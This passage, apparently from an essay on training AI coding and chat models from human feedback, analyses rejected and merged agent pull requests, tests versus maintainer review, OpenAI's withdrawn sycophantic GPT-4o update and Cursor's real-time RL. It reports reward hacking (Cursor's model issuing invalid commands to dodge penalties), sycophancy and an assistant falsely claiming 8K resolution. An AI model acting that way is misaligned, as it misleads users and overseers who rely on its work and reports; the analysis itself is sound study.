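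Rejections need sorting by cause before anyone trains a model on them. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues read 353 rejected pull requests by hand. They found clear faults in the agent's work in 35.7%, workflow causes such as duplicates or inactivity in 31.2%, and no visible reason in the remaining 33.1%. The agent was therefore at fault in between 35.7% and 68.8% of these rejections. The share also depends on the agent, since workflow causes explained 45% of Devin's rejections but 17% of Codex's. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), which covers 8,106 attempted bug fixes, also finds both failed checks and problems of workflow or timing.

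In Qi and colleagues' data, 61% of rejections had no stated reason. This share may be higher than Peralta and colleagues' because they tried to leave out pull requests that no human had discussed. Some rejections didn't involve a human decision. Devin closed 37 of its own pull requests after a week of inactivity, and a developer who counted these as overrides would be training the reward model on automatic closures.

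Acceptances are no more reliable as feedback. In 81% of Codex's merged fixes, the person who started the agent also merged the result. Across agents, most self-merges took less than an hour and had no written comment. One owner merged a 19-line fix four minutes after opening it. The fix was supposed to store the result of a calculation for reuse, but the new code never saved it, so the program kept recalculating it every time.

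None of this shows that an employer's incentives influenced reviewers. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and the studies don't record who pays whom. Maintainers might be reluctant because they have a policy against agents, too few reviewers or bad experiences with earlier fixes. To isolate an employer's influence, a developer would need reviewers whose targets changed, such as programmers whose company began to count merged changes in their performance reviews.

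### What tests remove and what they miss

Automated tests look like the ideal outcome for code. A test's result doesn't depend on who wrote the change, how long the description is, or what the project's maintainers think of agents. Training on test results therefore removes the influence of the maintainers' general willingness to merge and of the author's standing.

Tests also remove preferences that a developer would want to keep. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three well-known Python projects to review 296 pull requests by AI models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which scores fixes by running tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. Their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, and they would have rejected roughly half of the changes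 that passed. Some of the rejected changes broke other code or didn't solve the problem, but others worked and were badly written or ignored the project's standards.

These figures already allow for inconsistent reviewing. METR also showed the maintainers 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 34% became 50%. With only 47 changes, the 95% interval for the 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put that model's adjusted rate between 42% and 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR notes that later ones may do better. Unlike a human contributor, the models also had no chance to respond to comments.

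The maintainers' objections to style can reflect real difficulties in maintaining the code, even when they might look like local habits that a developer should remove. If a fix works today but takes the next programmer three hours to understand, the maintainer has a reason to reject it that no test measures. That extra work belongs in the value of the action, as the clinic's limited cardiology appointments do. There is much less reason to include a rule about where to put blank lines.

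Tests can also miss plain faults. When Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the promised speed and 14 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered. Among the rejected fixes they re-ran, one made a browser tool 1.19 times as fast, but the tool then found only 1,334 of the 2,000 interactive elements on a page. That fix would have earned a reward based on speed alone. Agents sometimes write their own tests, but several of these also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that the fix had any effect.

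A reasonable design rejects changes that fail the tests and uses reviewers' choices within each repository to rank the rest. The developer could then check the ranking against a later outcome, such as how long another programmer takes to modify the code six months later. Counting reverted changes is easier, but *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) warns that projects also revert sound code during redesigns.

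### Users who approve too early

Users are closest to the result of a model's answer, but they usually rate the answer before they know the result. Partly for this reason, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update of 25 April 2025 added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The updated model endorsed users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

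OpenAI's tests hadn't caught the problem. Its automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results. The trial partly measured the same kind of approval as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model trained too far toward winning approval. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

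The users in this episode were responding to agreeable answers, and no employer was rewarding them for their clicks. Institutional priorities entered at the launch decision, when OpenAI gave favourable user data more weight than the experts' doubts. OpenAI doesn't say whether commercial pressure played a part, gives no figures for how much each change contributed, and describes its explanation as an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

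Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a way to do that in *RLHS*. They trained a shopping assistant on feedback given after a simulated purchase. The simulation used the product's real features rather than the assistant's claims about them, so the assistant couldn't earn a better rating by exaggerating. For comparison, they trained another assistant on feedback given straight after the conversation. In one example, that assistant told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

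They then recruited 200 people to shop with one assistant or the other. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether the product met their requirements. A purchase that didn't meet them scored −1. One that did scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a suitable $500 television scored 0.8 if the cheapest suitable one cost $400. Buying nothing scored 0.

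| | Immediate feedback | Feedback after simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted buying | 64% | 23% |

Before the result, users could not tell the two assistants apart, so a developer comparing their immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one.

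The experiment simplifies real advice. A language model supplied the training feedback instead of people, and each shopper had a stated requirement that was easy to check. Participants who didn't buy anything learned nothing more about the products, which is the selective-labels problem again. Hindsight corrects a mistaken forecast, but it doesn't correct an incentive such as the referral bonus.

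Some companies now train models on users' behaviour almost continuously. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version of its model every five hours. In trials, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. Whether an edit stays is a better outcome to measure than a click, but most of Cursor's feedback arrives within an hour, much too soon to judge whether code is easy to maintain.

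Cursor's account also shows that a model can learn to cause missing outcomes, whereas in the clinical examples they resulted from clinicians' choices. The company at first discarded cases in which the model issued an invalid command, so those cases carried no penalty. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a hard task has a 20% chance of success. A genuine attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid command earns 0. The model began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was editing less.

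Cursor is also exploring models tailored to individual organisations whose coding patterns differ from the norm. This would be useful for a company with sound conventions. But if a company's programmers accept edits quickly because managers count finished tasks, the tailored model will learn to treat bad code that nobody had time to remove as a success. Before training on a company's edits, Cursor could ask programmers from outside the company to review a random sample of those that were kept.
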